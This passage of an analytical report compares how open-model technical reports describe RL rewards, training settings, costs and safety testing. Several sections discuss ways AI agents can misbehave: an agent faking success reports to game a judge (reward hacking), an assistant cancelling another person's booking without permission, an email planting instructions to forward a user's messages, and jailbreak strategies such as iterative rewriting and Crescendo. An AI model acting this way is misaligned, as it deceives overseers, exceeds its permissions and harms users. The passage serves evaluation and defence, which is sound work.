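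Updating the critic is an advantage over using a fixed judge, which may stop telling good answers apart once they all exceed its ability. It's less certain that the critic's skills carry over from one kind of task to another. Practice at spotting bad algebra may make it more careful about facts and logic, but it's hard to see why that would help it recognize a good opening line. The team could have tested this by training one model with an updated critic and another with a frozen one, but it reports no such comparison.

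### How far the published rubrics specify the reward

The Kimi Team prints five rubrics in an appendix. Three are "core" rubrics, which express the values it wants in an assistant:

- **Clarity and relevance** favours short answers that deal with the user's whole request, and a single clear choice where the user asks for one.
- **Conversational fluency and engagement** favours natural dialogue, useful observations, a suitable tone and sparing use of follow-up questions.
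- **Objective and grounded interaction** penalizes flattery and commentary on the user's question.

The other two are "prescriptive" rubrics, meant to prevent reward hacking. A response must not open with praise for the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good response. The ban on self-justification removes an obvious way to exploit the scoring. When the same model writes and judges responses, claiming that an answer meets every requirement may raise its score more than improving the answer would.

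These rubrics help explain K2's manner, but they fall well short of specifying its reward. Each is described in a paragraph or less, and the report omits the prompt that presented them to the critic. The list also seems incomplete. The note on limitations says the prescriptive rules forbid hedges such as "I might be wrong", but neither of the two printed rules mentions hedging. The team's staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction, and the report includes none of them.

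A reader also can't tell how much each rubric counted. Some rubrics could be mandatory, but the team doesn't say which. The critic may weigh the others against its "internal priors", so part of the scoring standard is in the critic's parameters. A group could use the finished K2 as a critic, but the critic changed throughout training, so the finished model may not score responses as earlier versions did.

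The RL algorithm needs a number for each response, but the critic produces a ranking, and two groups following the published description could convert that ranking differently. With four responses, one group might score each by the share of comparisons it won, giving 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The average is 0.5, so training makes the second-best response more likely. If another group gives 1 to the winner and 0 to the rest, the average is 0.25 and training makes the second-best response less likely.

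The team describes the self-critique reward only in general terms, and the details it published concern conversation. None of the five rubrics covers choosing a tool, checking a result or knowing when to stop. The team warns that its rubrics may reward confidence where caution would be better. If that overconfidence carries over to agentic tasks, an agent might not tell the user when a fix is only partly tested.

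### Reward hacking

Judge errors are more serious in RL than in filtering synthetic data, because RL can train the model to repeat behavior that the judge wrongly rewards. Scoring well this way without doing the task is called reward hacking.

In the earlier example, a judge accepts 95 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures. If the agent completes 20 per cent of its tasks, honest work earns an average reward of 0.27. But if the agent sometimes skips the work and writes a confident report of success, and the judge accepts 40 per cent of those reports, skipping the work earns an average of 0.40, so training encourages it. The judge's 10 per cent error rate was measured on ordinary failures, so it does not reflect how often the judge accepts false reports. A developer would have to keep measuring the error rate during training, on the attempts the model has learned to make.

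DeepSeek's researchers give the plainest account of reward hacking. The second stage of R1's RL lasted 1,700 steps, and they used general requests and preference-based rewards only in the last 400. They found that training for longer on those rewards may lead to hacking, which they document in a supplementary section. Limiting the number of steps with these rewards is a crude defence, but it is easy to copy because DeepSeek gives the number. It would suit agents less well, because they may need long training to learn long tasks.

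The GLM-4.5 Team trained a model on instruction following alone and saw no clear evidence of reward hacking up to about 1,000 steps. The reward combined fixed rules, a learned reward model and a critique model. As it rose, so did the model's score on SysBench-ISR, an instruction-following test. Comparing the reward with an outside test is good practice, because if the model were only exploiting flaws in the reward, its test score should stay flat while the reward rose.

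But this was instruction following, where the model writes a response and can't change anything else. An agent can tamper with its environment, for example by leaving a database in a state that passes the check without completing the task. The GLM-4.5 Team shows no matching curve for its search, coding or tool-use training. It says that mixing several kinds of feedback reduced hacking, but it doesn't give the weights in the mixture or report a run with one source removed.

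Language mixing, heavy repetition and formatting mistakes often appeared in under 1 per cent of GLM-4.5's outputs, too rarely for ordinary training to correct them efficiently. Zhipu therefore collected prompts likely to trigger these faults and penalized them when they appeared. A developer could handle rare hacks the same way, using tasks on which an agent is likely to cheat, but it would first have to recognize the cheating.

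| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for agent tasks | No tool-using tasks | Type not stated | Tests for software | Exact calls, tests, final answers, rules or an LLM judge |
| Judge or reward model | Own reward model, trained on V3's verdicts | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and an unnamed reward model | K2 itself and unnamed judges | Not named |
| Judge's instructions | Printed for the preference pairs | Not given | Five rubrics, no full prompt | Not given |
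| Weights between rewards | Equal for accuracy and format, otherwise a plain sum | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Judge's error rate | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Reward hacking | Reported for preference rewards | No measurements | Countermeasures, no measurements | None clear in about 1,000 steps of instruction following |

The missing error rates may be the easiest of these gaps to fill. A developer could publish the share of attempts scoring 1 that people judged to be real successes, without revealing any tasks or prompts. For software, it could run a second set of tests that the agent had never been scored on and report the results. With either figure, an outside group could tell whether a disappointing replication was likely due to its judge.

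Outside groups could avoid most of the undisclosed judges by training only on tasks that a program can check, though they would lose the open-ended work that K2's critic was built for. They would still need accurate reference answers, because even a simple rule gives bad rewards if the reference answer is wrong. In a small-scale experiment on science questions, the GLM-4.5 Team got its best results from training on a small set of expert-verified multiple-choice questions, well ahead of training on data of mixed quality.

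### Rewards in GLM-5

Zhipu's next report, *GLM-5*, describes a heavier reliance on checkable tasks for agents. The team built verifiable environments for software engineering, terminal work and multi-step search, including more than 10,000 for software. *GLM-4.5* gives no such count. The reasoning stage also included questions designed to require tools. In that stage, a judge model or evaluation system chosen for each subject and data source gave every attempt a reward of 0 or 1.

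The GLM-5 Team is also more explicit about why it mixes rewards in general training. Rules are precise but cover only what a programmer can write down. A learned model that gives each finished response a single score is consistent and efficient, but the model in training can exploit superficial patterns in its scoring. A generative reward model, a language model that produces an evaluation, is harder to exploit but less consistent. If it gives the same answer a score of 6 on one reading and 8 on the next, the difference may affect training as if it were real. DeepSeek's four verdicts per pair were one remedy. Averaging four independent readings halves the typical error but takes four times as much computation.

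A group designing a reward needs to understand these trade-offs, and *GLM-4.5* described fewer of them. But the trade-offs are stated only in general terms, without figures for how much each type of reward was hacked or how much its scores varied.

The team also noticed that models trained only on model-written answers drifted towards verbose, formulaic prose, so it added answers by human experts as examples of style. Scores can rise during this drift if the judges reward such prose, which is one reason to keep people involved even when the automatic rewards look good.

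GLM-5's fine-tuning data required finer judgement than any of these rewards provide. The team kept trajectories that contained mistakes but excluded the mistaken parts from what the model was trained to imitate, so that it could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them. Someone or something has to identify the wrong steps within a successful attempt, which a single score at the end can't do.

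## The training algorithm, its settings and its cost

The training algorithm turns the rewards for a model's attempts into changes to its parameters, so two labs with identical environments and rewards can still end up with different agents. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all reinforce attempts that score above the average for the same task, but they differ in how much each attempt changes the model and in how much of the formula they publish.

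### DeepSeek's objective

DeepSeek calls its version Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and *DeepSeek-R1* contains the full formula. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training adjusts the parameters to raise this quantity:

> Average over the group of [ min(ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A) − β × D ]

A is the answer's advantage, which measures how far it beat the group:

> A = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

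ρ is the answer's probability under the model now, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. "Clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to push an answer further once its probability has changed a lot. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If 8 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, and each of the 15 wrong answers has an advantage of −0.26. Moonshot's formula leaves out this division, so a single right answer among 16 counts less than twice as much as each right answer when there are eight.

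DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first RL stage, where 0.2 is a common choice. The allowed range for ρ is therefore −9 to 11. A ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so the lower limit never applies, and clipping never stops training from making a bad answer even less likely. DeepSeek found that a low ε cut off the learning signal from many tokens and hurt performance, while a high one risked instability. The drift penalty is also weak. With β at 0.001, an answer that has become ten times as likely as under the reference copy incurs a penalty of about 0.0014, compared with advantages of around 1.

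The printed formula uses the probability of a whole answer, but the researchers' remark about tokens suggests that they clipped each token separately. A 1,000-token answer becomes 11 times as likely, enough to reach the limit, if the probability of each token rises by an average of 0.24 per cent, whereas with per-token clipping a single token would have to become 11 times as likely. A group can settle the question with little compute by trying both methods on a small model.

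GRPO is an alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs less computing power. PPO, a widely used algorithm, also trains a second model to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. The second model is usually about as large as the first, and the reward is hard to predict when the first model may later correct its own working. In DeepSeek's test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with a setting called λ at its usual value of 0.95, but nearly caught up when DeepSeek raised λ to 1. An outside group that tested only the usual value would have wrongly concluded that PPO was much worse than GRPO.

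### R1's settings and bill

The revised *DeepSeek-R1* specifies most of what a group would need to repeat the RL on its own questions.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000003 |
| Drift penalty (β) | 0.001, with a new reference copy every 400 steps |
| Answers per question | 16 |
| Questions per step | 32, making 512 answers |
| Answers generated per round | 8,192, split into 16 batches and used once |
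| Maximum answer length | 32,768 tokens; R1-Zero's rose to 65,536 after step 8,200 |
| Sampling temperature | 1, then 0.7 in R1's second stage |
| Steps | 10,400 for R1-Zero; 1,700 for R1's second stage |

Sampling temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. At higher temperatures in the second stage, R1's output became incoherent. The researchers state ε only for R1's first stage, and they don't give the number of steps in that stage. They do report that supervised fine-tuning used two to three passes over the data, batches of 128, and a learning rate that fell from 0.00005 to 0.000005.

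R1-Zero trained on 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, and R1 trained on the same number for about 80 hours. Creating fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU hours, bringing the total to 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the researchers' assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. This total excludes the researchers' salaries, preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model (run on older A100 GPUs), and the training of the base model. DeepSeek-V3's whole training run, which included the base model, cost about $5.6 million at the same rental price.

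Training R1-Zero cost $202,000 and involved about 5.3 million generated answers, so generating and learning from each answer cost roughly four cents. Each round of 8,192 answers took about 18 minutes. If each round had also waited five minutes for tests run in parallel, the GPUs would have sat idle for 54 hours in total, adding about $55,000. An agent also has to wait for its tools during an attempt, so these figures are a poor guide to what Moonshot or Zhipu spent.

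DeepSeek's researchers also reported failures. When they trained against the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, got worse. The original preprint of January 2025 described two other unsuccessful attempts. One used a reward model to score each step of the reasoning, but it was hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. The other used a tree search over partial answers, which can branch in too many ways. Both methods might still work for agents, whose tool calls divide an attempt into steps and return results that a program can sometimes check. Other groups can still use the list to avoid some expensive experiments, and neither Moonshot nor Zhipu has published a similar one for agent training.

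### The missing value in Kimi K2's objective

Moonshot took its algorithm from Kimi K1.5. As *Kimi K2* presents it, training lowers this quantity:

> Average over the group of [ r − mean r − τ × log(new probability ÷ old probability) ]²

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the two probabilities are those of the whole attempt under the model in training and under the previous version that produced it. A square can't go below zero, so the best possible value for an attempt is zero. It reaches zero when

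> new probability ÷ old probability = e^((r − mean r) ÷ τ)

The formula therefore sets a target for how much more or less likely each attempt should become. Suppose the agent tries to fix the calendar bug four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the successes are 0.5 above the mean and the failures are 0.5 below it.

| τ | Target for a success | Target for a failure |
|---|---|---|
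| 0.1 | 148 times as likely | 1/148 as likely |
| 1 | 1.65 times as likely | 0.61 times as likely |
| 10 | 1.05 times as likely | 0.95 times as likely |

The Kimi Team doesn't give the value of τ. The appendices mention a τ of 30, but that value is from a small test of QK-Clip.

A target of 148 can mean only a small increase per token, because an attempt may run to thousands of tokens. Spread over 1,000 tokens, a 148-fold increase is about half a per cent per token. The team may also replace the batch with new attempts before the model reaches the target.

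How much τ matters depends on how many updates the team makes with each batch. Before the first update, the new and old probabilities are equal, so the logarithm of their ratio is zero and τ affects only the size of the change, not its direction. Much of that effect disappears too, because K2's RL uses Muon, an optimizer that rescales each update to a standard size. A wrong guess at τ might therefore do little harm with one update per batch, but with 20, a low τ would let the model keep moving towards the successes long after a high τ had stopped it. The Kimi Team discloses neither τ nor the number of updates, so readers have to guess τ without knowing how much a wrong guess would matter. A value borrowed from K1.5 would only be a starting point, since K2 is a different model trained on a wider range of tasks.

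τ has another effect, because the team added a second objective to the first. The "PTX loss" has the model imitate a set of hand-picked examples during RL, so that it doesn't forget what they teach or fit itself too closely to the RL tasks. Changing τ changes how strongly the RL part pulls against this imitation. The team says the addition substantially improved performance across domains, but doesn't give the number of examples, their subjects or the weight of the PTX loss.

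### GLM-4.5's objective as printed

The version of *GLM-4.5* from August 2025 prints this objective for training its search and coding agents:

> Average over the group of [ r − mean r ]

This is always zero, because differences from a group's mean cancel out. For the four attempts at the calendar bug, the terms are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The formula also contains no probability from the model, so changing the parameters can't affect it. Nobody could have trained GLM-4.5 with it, so the team must have left out a term by mistake.

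There are several plausible candidates for the missing term. The simplest would multiply each difference by the logarithm of the attempt's probability. GRPO, which the GLM-4.5 Team says it used for reasoning (without the drift penalty), would multiply each difference by the ratio of new to old probability, usually with clipping. However, the sentence introducing the agent formula closely matches the one in *Kimi K2*, so the intended formula may have been Moonshot's squared version.

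These methods all treat a new attempt the same way but differ in how they treat an older one. The table shows how strongly each would reinforce a successful attempt that scored 0.5 above the mean, first when the model has just produced it and then after updates have made it three times as likely. The numbers for Moonshot's version leave out a constant factor.

| Missing term | Fresh attempt | Already three times as likely |
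|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability ratio, no clipping | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability ratio, clipped at 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Moonshot's square, τ = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Moonshot's square, τ = 1 | 0.5 | −0.60 |

In the last case, training would start to undo the change. Zhipu trained its agents on a system that lets attempts go out of date, which is where the missing term matters most. It would hardly matter if Zhipu had used every attempt immediately.

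The team notes that the formula counts only tokens the model wrote towards the update, not replies from tools. Otherwise, training would also make the model more likely to generate the test logs and web pages from successful attempts, even though it doesn't control that text in real use.

### Length, temperature and difficulty

RL tends to make answers longer. To keep K2 efficient, the Kimi Team set a maximum number of tokens for each type of task, then cut off and penalized any attempt that exceeded it. The exact limit could affect how an agent works, because one set too low would penalize it for running the tests a second time. The team gives neither the limits nor the size of the penalty. It reports that the method made K2 much more concise. However, *Kimi K2* also lists excessive output as a limitation, which sometimes leads to incomplete tool calls when a tool's definition is unclear.

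Moonshot and Zhipu handled sampling temperature in nearly opposite ways. For K2, Moonshot started with a high temperature on tasks such as creative writing and complex reasoning, so that the model would try varied approaches, and lowered it as training went on. For GLM-4.5, Zhipu raised the temperature whenever the average reward levelled off, reasoning that the model had become too predictable to discover anything new. Only Zhipu gives a rule for choosing the value: it tested a range of temperatures on held-out problems and took the highest that lowered performance by no more than 1 per cent. Another group could follow that rule without knowing Zhipu's numbers, whereas K2's schedule is a curve with no values on either axis.

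Most of the experimental evidence in *GLM-4.5* comes from reasoning RL on a smaller model, whose size the team doesn't state. In one experiment, the team switched halfway to problems that the model failed in all 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512. Scores kept rising, while those of a run that stayed on moderately difficult problems levelled off. Such hard problems rarely produce a success to learn from. If the model solves one in 1 per cent of attempts, a group of 16 has only a 15 per cent chance of containing a success. Identifying each problem also takes hundreds of attempts. At R1-Zero's four cents an answer, 512 would cost about $20, and agent attempts would probably cost far more.

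Another of these experiments seems to contradict DeepSeek's results. R1-Zero's scores jumped when DeepSeek doubled its maximum answer length late in training, but the GLM-4.5 Team found that raising the limit in stages did permanent harm compared with allowing 64,000 tokens from the start. The models' different starting points probably explain the conflict. GLM-4.5 had already learned to write answers of that length in fine-tuning, and a shorter limit made it unlearn them. R1-Zero had no fine-tuning and began with short answers. An outside group that copies either schedule needs to copy the earlier training too.

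The team also found that the model learned faster in code RL when the loss weighted every token equally than when it weighted every answer equally. With equal weight per answer, each token in a 10,000-token answer gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer. The choice could matter even more for agents, whose attempts vary widely in length, but the team reports no such comparison for them.

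The Qwen Team also used GRPO for Qwen3's reasoning RL, on 3,995 problems. The largest model's score on the 2024 mathematics competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. This is hard to compare with R1-Zero's 10,400 steps because the team describes its batches only as "large". The whole run would have used about 87,000 answers at R1-Zero's 512 per step, or 1.4 million at 8,192 per step. Unlike R1-Zero, Qwen3 also started from a model that had already learned to reason from examples. The team gives no step count for the later stage in which Qwen3 was trained to use tools.

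### Alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning

Agent RL is slow, so when training GLM-4.5, Zhipu paused RL after a set number of steps or when the model stopped improving. It then fine-tuned a new starting model on the RL-trained model's answers and resumed RL on harder tasks. The new model starts with much of what the earlier one learned through RL, so it wastes fewer early attempts.

The team does not publish the number of rounds or the scores before and after each one. The nearest evidence is in *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes a similar process carried out once. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model, applied RL, used the resulting model to write most of a larger fine-tuning set, fine-tuned the original base model on that set, and applied RL again.

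| Test | First fine-tuning | First RL | Second fine-tuning | Second RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 mathematics competition | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

The second fine-tuning restarted from the base model but kept the gains from the first RL stage and added to them. Some of the improvement, especially on code editing, must come from new data, since DeepSeek added software engineering examples at that point. Still, the table shows roughly what each stage contributed. Outside groups could use a similar table for K2 or GLM-4.5 to decide whether to spend their money on fine-tuning data or on RL, and publishing it would not reveal either model's tasks or prompts.

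### Slow attempts and out-of-date models

In synchronous training, the simplest arrangement, the model finishes a full round of attempts before it is updated. This suits short answers, but it leaves GPUs idle when some attempts take much longer than others. If seven attempts to fix a bug take 5 minutes each, the eighth takes 40, and each occupies one GPU, the GPUs are busy only 23 per cent of the time.

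Moonshot trained K2 synchronously, with generation and updating taking turns on the same machines. It paused the longest attempts and resumed them in the next round, after the model had been updated, so two "old" models each generated part of the same attempt. The formula for the training objective allows for only one, and *Kimi K2* doesn't explain which probability the team used.

Zhipu trained synchronously for reasoning and asynchronously for agents. According to *GLM-4.5*, some GPUs generated attempts continuously while others updated the model and periodically sent over the new parameters. Training doesn't have to wait for the 40-minute attempt, but the model may have been updated many times before that attempt ends. The algorithm then has to correct for the difference between the current model and the older one that produced the attempt, or discard attempts that are too old. Zhipu doesn't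 give the interval between transfers or a maximum age for attempts, and the correction would have been in the missing part of its formula.

To speed up generation, Zhipu also rounded the model's parameters to 8 bits when generating attempts, but trained at 16 bits. So even a new attempt came from a slightly different model than the one being trained.

DeepSeek's researchers proposed asynchronous evaluation as a way to do more RL on software engineering after R1. For the later GLM-5, Zhipu separated running environments from updating the model more fully. As a result, the rules for handling old attempts matter more in training than they did for R1, which used each round of answers within 16 updates.

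### What the released software supplies

Zhipu's RL framework, slime, is the more substantial of the two releases. One part trains the model, another generates and scores attempts, and a data buffer passes material between them. Slime supports both arrangements described above, and agent frameworks can connect to it through a standard web interface. Specialist engineers need a long time to build such a system for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so an outside group saves a lot of time by starting from slime.

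The training framework's code may also help readers reconstruct GLM-4.5's broken formula, since working software has to contain a complete objective. But the framework supports many kinds of training, so its code alone doesn't show what Zhipu did in July 2025. To recover that recipe, a reader would need the run's configuration files, its tasks and the code that scored them.

The only function of Moonshot's checkpoint-engine is to transfer updated parameters from training to generation. This is difficult for a model of K2's size because training and generation divide the parameters among GPUs differently. The Kimi Team chose to broadcast all the parameters to every machine and have each keep the ones it uses, which moves several times more data than necessary but avoids complicated coordination. A full transfer takes less than 30 seconds. Over the 650 rounds in R1-Zero's run, that would add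 up to about five hours.

Neither program includes any of the developers' own training environments or a value for τ. They mainly help groups that already have good tasks and many GPUs. A university laboratory training an 8-billion-parameter model on one machine would gain little from a tool that moves a trillion parameters in half a minute.

### Settings disclosed for reasoning and for agents

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
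|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Complete | GRPO, no formula or settings | Complete except for τ | GRPO for reasoning; incomplete for agents |
| Attempts per task in RL | 16 | "High" | Not given | Not given |
| RL batch size | 512 answers | "Large" | Not given | Not given |
| RL learning rate | Given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| RL steps | Given for two of three runs | 170 for reasoning | Not given | About 1,000 shown for instruction following |
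| Post-training compute | 147,000 GPU hours | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Steps, batch size, compute or learning curve for agent RL | No tool use in RL | None | None | None |

The bottom row is empty for all three models that were trained with tools. GLM-4.5's BrowseComp graph shows how the finished model performs as it gets more turns, not how it improved during training. The Kimi Team writes that it used more compute for RL than it did for K1.5, but doesn't say how much more.

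A published learning curve would especially help a small group decide whether to keep training. Suppose its coding agent gains two points in the first 200 steps and then stalls. If Moonshot's agent also stalled there but began improving quickly at step 1,000, the group should keep paying for GPUs. If Moonshot's agent gained ten points in its first 200 steps, something is wrong with the group's tasks, rewards or settings, and more training would waste money.

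## Safety post-training and what outside tests found

An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks doesn't learn to refuse harmful ones. Developers add safety post-training to teach refusal, and run safety tests to check whether it worked. The five reports tend to treat the training, the test scores and the safety of a model with tools as the same thing, although a model can behave safely in chat and still be dangerous as an agent.

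Suppose an office assistant has access to email and calendars. A user might ask it to look up everyone in the finance team and send each of them a fake password notice. Every step is routine office work, so the assistant has to recognize the harm in the task as a whole. An email in the inbox might contain instructions for any AI that reads it to forward the user's messages to an outside address, and the assistant has to read the email without obeying it. Or the user might want to move a meeting when the only suitable room is taken, and the assistant is able to cancel the other booking but doesn't have permission to. Chat tests cover harmful requests, but they can't measure how an assistant handles instructions planted in a tool's results or access it shouldn't use.

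### Safety training in the five reports

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the fullest account. DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts and responses, with the same batch size and learning rate as its helpfulness model. The safety model scores each response individually instead of comparing two, and it evaluates R1's reasoning as well as the final answer. This matters because a model can produce dangerous instructions in its reasoning even when its final answer refuses the request. However, the paper describes the data inconsistently. The main text says the responses were labelled "safe" or "unsafe", but a supplementary section says they were ranked, which requires a different training method.

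DeepSeek put each general request in either a safety set or a helpfulness set, and only the matching reward model scored the answer. A flat refusal could therefore earn the full reward on a safety question, even if a careful answer would have been more useful. The scoring also did not penalize an answer for being dangerous if the request was in the helpfulness set.

The RL data included 12,000 safety questions, but DeepSeek probably trained R1 on only a fraction of them. It did not use general requests until the last 400 steps of the second RL stage. If each step still had 32 questions, those steps included 12,800 questions in total. Safety questions made up 15 to 18 per cent of the general requests, depending on how one reads DeepSeek's totals, so R1 would have been trained on roughly 2,000 of them. The number would be lower if the batches also included mathematics and code, and higher if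 DeepSeek favoured safety questions.

For K2, Moonshot used its hand-written prompts on harmful subjects to generate harder attacks. *Kimi K2* describes an "attack model" that rewrites these prompts as role-play, fiction or academic discussion. A "target model" responds, and a judge uses a task-specific rubric to decide whether the attack got past the target's safeguards. The attack model then writes another version. For example, it might turn a question about forging an invoice into a scene in a crime novel, and later into a lecture on the history of fraud.

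An outside group could build this loop, but it would have to choose nearly every detail. The Kimi Team doesn't give the number of prompts, name the attack model or the judge, or say whether the target was K2 itself. It also doesn't publish a policy on which requests K2 should refuse, answer with a warning or simply answer. If the reward depends only on whether attacks fail, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Developers usually prevent this by mixing in harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a novelist's question about how detectives trace forged invoices, but the team doesn't mention any.

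*GLM-4.5* mentions safety training but gives little detail. Annotators compared pairs of responses and chose the better one using criteria including instruction following, safety and factual correctness. Zhipu then trained a reward model on these choices. A single choice doesn't show why the annotator made it, so the reward model has to learn from many examples when safety should outweigh the other criteria. The team doesn't explain how annotators were supposed to choose when the more helpful response was also the more dangerous one.

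The V3 and Qwen3 technical reports have no section on safety. V3 may still have had safety training much like R1's, because DeepSeek says it built R1's reward models on the V3 pipeline.

None of these accounts covers safety training with tools, and the rewards for agent tasks could work against it. Suppose the office assistant, trained with GLM-4.5's end-to-end reward, cancels someone else's booking to free a room. If the check covers only the user's meeting, the assistant gets a reward of 1. An assistant that reports the conflict without moving the meeting gets 0, so training makes the unauthorized cancellation more likely. Zhipu may have prevented this by checking for forbidden changes, but it hasn't published its checks. Moonshot's test suites have the same weakness, since a repair passes whether or not the agent opened a file of passwords while making it.

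### Kimi K2's red-team test

The Kimi Team tested the result by attacking K2 and three other open-weight models with Promptfoo, a public tool that generates adversarial prompts. A Promptfoo "plugin" produces one kind of harmful request, such as requests about illegal drugs, and a "strategy" disguises that request. The iterative jailbreak strategy keeps revising a request to get past the model's refusals, while Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns. People reviewed the results, with one reviewer for each set of cases.

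*Kimi K2* reports the share of responses that passed, so higher numbers are safer. These are the results for iterative jailbreaks:

| Type of request | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 update) | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (hate speech, self-harm and similar) | 92.16 | 66.67 | 72.55 | 74.51 |
| Criminal | 57.57 | 21.21 | 25.76 | 53.03 |
| Misinformation | 63.97 | 53.97 | 84.13 | 69.84 |
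| Privacy | 76.67 | 100 | 93.33 | 96.67 |
| Security | 43.90 | 60.97 | 43.90 | 78.04 |

The team highlights the top row, where K2 has a clear lead. But K2 has the lowest score on privacy and ties for the lowest on security. Those two rows matter more for an agent because they include attempts to extract personal data from a database, obtain malicious code and discover which tools a model can use.

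K2's strengths fit the little that Moonshot discloses about its training. The training loop is itself an iterative jailbreak, and its seed prompts covered violence, fraud and discrimination, which fall mostly under the harmful and criminal headings. K2 may have done well there because the test resembled its training. The team says it did no "targeted optimization" for particular test scenarios, which could still be true, since training on similar attacks can improve a model's results even if its developers didn't train it for the test.

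The samples are small. For each plugin and strategy, the team generated three prompts, or six if the combination worked in both English and Chinese. Eleven plugins covered criminal requests, which makes at most 66 prompts per strategy. K2's score of 57.57 per cent matches 38 passes out of 66, Qwen3's matches 35 and V3's matches 14. K2's lead over V3 is much too large to be due to chance, but its lead over Qwen3 is only three prompts, and chance could move K2's score by about 12 points either way. Chemical and biological weapons, perhaps the most serious subject on the list, would account for six prompts per strategy.

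A pass also doesn't always mean that the model recognized the danger. The team notes that some prompts lost their meaning after repeated rewriting, so a harmless response to one of them is weak evidence of the model's safety. The same problem affects prompts in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Most scores on these prompts were high, which the team takes as a sign that encoding hardly weakens the models' defences. But a model that can't decode a request will also pass. To rule this out, the team would need to encode some harmless questions and count how many the models could answer.

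Some plugins in Moonshot's safety evaluation of K2 involve misuse of external tools, and the team writes that such tests "may have limited relevance" for "base LLMs". The team tested the post-trained K2, so the phrase can't mean models before post-training, as it usually does. It probably means models with no tools connected, on which tests of tool misuse are of little use. But Moonshot designed K2 to be an agent and had already connected it to tools for capability tests, so it could have run safety tests on those set-ups as well.

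### GLM-4.5 on a multiple-choice test

Zhipu tested GLM-4.5 on SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese on seven subjects, including mental health, privacy and illegal activities. *GLM-4.5* reports an average of 89.9 per cent for the model, against 90.5 for Kimi K2, 88.8 for the March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3, and 83.5 for the May 2025 update of R1. GLM-4.5's weakest subject was unfairness and bias, at 77.4, although K2, V3 and GPT-4.1 scored lower.

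The test is large and easy to repeat, and nobody has to judge the answers. It measures whether a model can pick the safe option from a list. A question might describe someone who finds a customer's bank details on a shared printer and ask what they should do. Nearly any capable model will choose the answer about returning them. The same model might write a program that searches a company's files for bank details if a user asked for one, because knowing the right answer doesn't ensure that a model will act on it.

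Comparing Zhipu's results with Moonshot's shows that models can have similar SafetyBench scores but differ widely in their resistance to jailbreaks. K2 and the March version of V3 differ by less than two points on SafetyBench but by 36 points on criminal requests with an iterative jailbreak. GLM-4.5's SafetyBench score would look much the same whether it was as resistant as K2 or as weak as V3. A high score is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks, and almost no evidence about planted instructions, because the test contains no tools.

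### DeepSeek's safety report on R1

The revised *DeepSeek-R1* includes a much more thorough safety evaluation, with several unfavourable results. DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for 1,120 in total. GPT-4o classified the model's answers as safe, unsafe or refusals, and on a sample its classifications matched people's more than 95 per cent of the time. In a second round, DeepSeek combined the questions with jailbreak instructions chosen at random from a set of 2,232.

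| | Unsafe, direct question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
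| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

DeepSeek runs a separate "risk control" system around R1 in its own service. The system compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If one matches, DeepSeek-V3 reviews the conversation against 11 written standards, and the service may withdraw the answer. DeepSeek publishes the review instructions in full, but not the keywords. People who download R1 don't get this protection, and DeepSeek recommends that they build a similar system themselves.

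DeepSeek attributes open models' vulnerability to jailbreaks to the lack of a risk control system when they are run locally, but that can't fully explain R1's results. Without risk control, V3 gave unsafe answers to 36.4 per cent of the jailbreak prompts, less than half of R1's rate, even though both models come from the same base.

The paper's summary is also more favourable than its figures. According to the summary, R1 handles questions about illegal and criminal behaviour exceptionally well. But without risk control, 28.9 per cent of R1's answers on that subject were unsafe, the highest rate of any model in the comparison. The praise fits only the version with risk control, where the rate falls to 6.6 per cent. For the downloadable model, which comes without risk control, the tables are a better guide than the summary.

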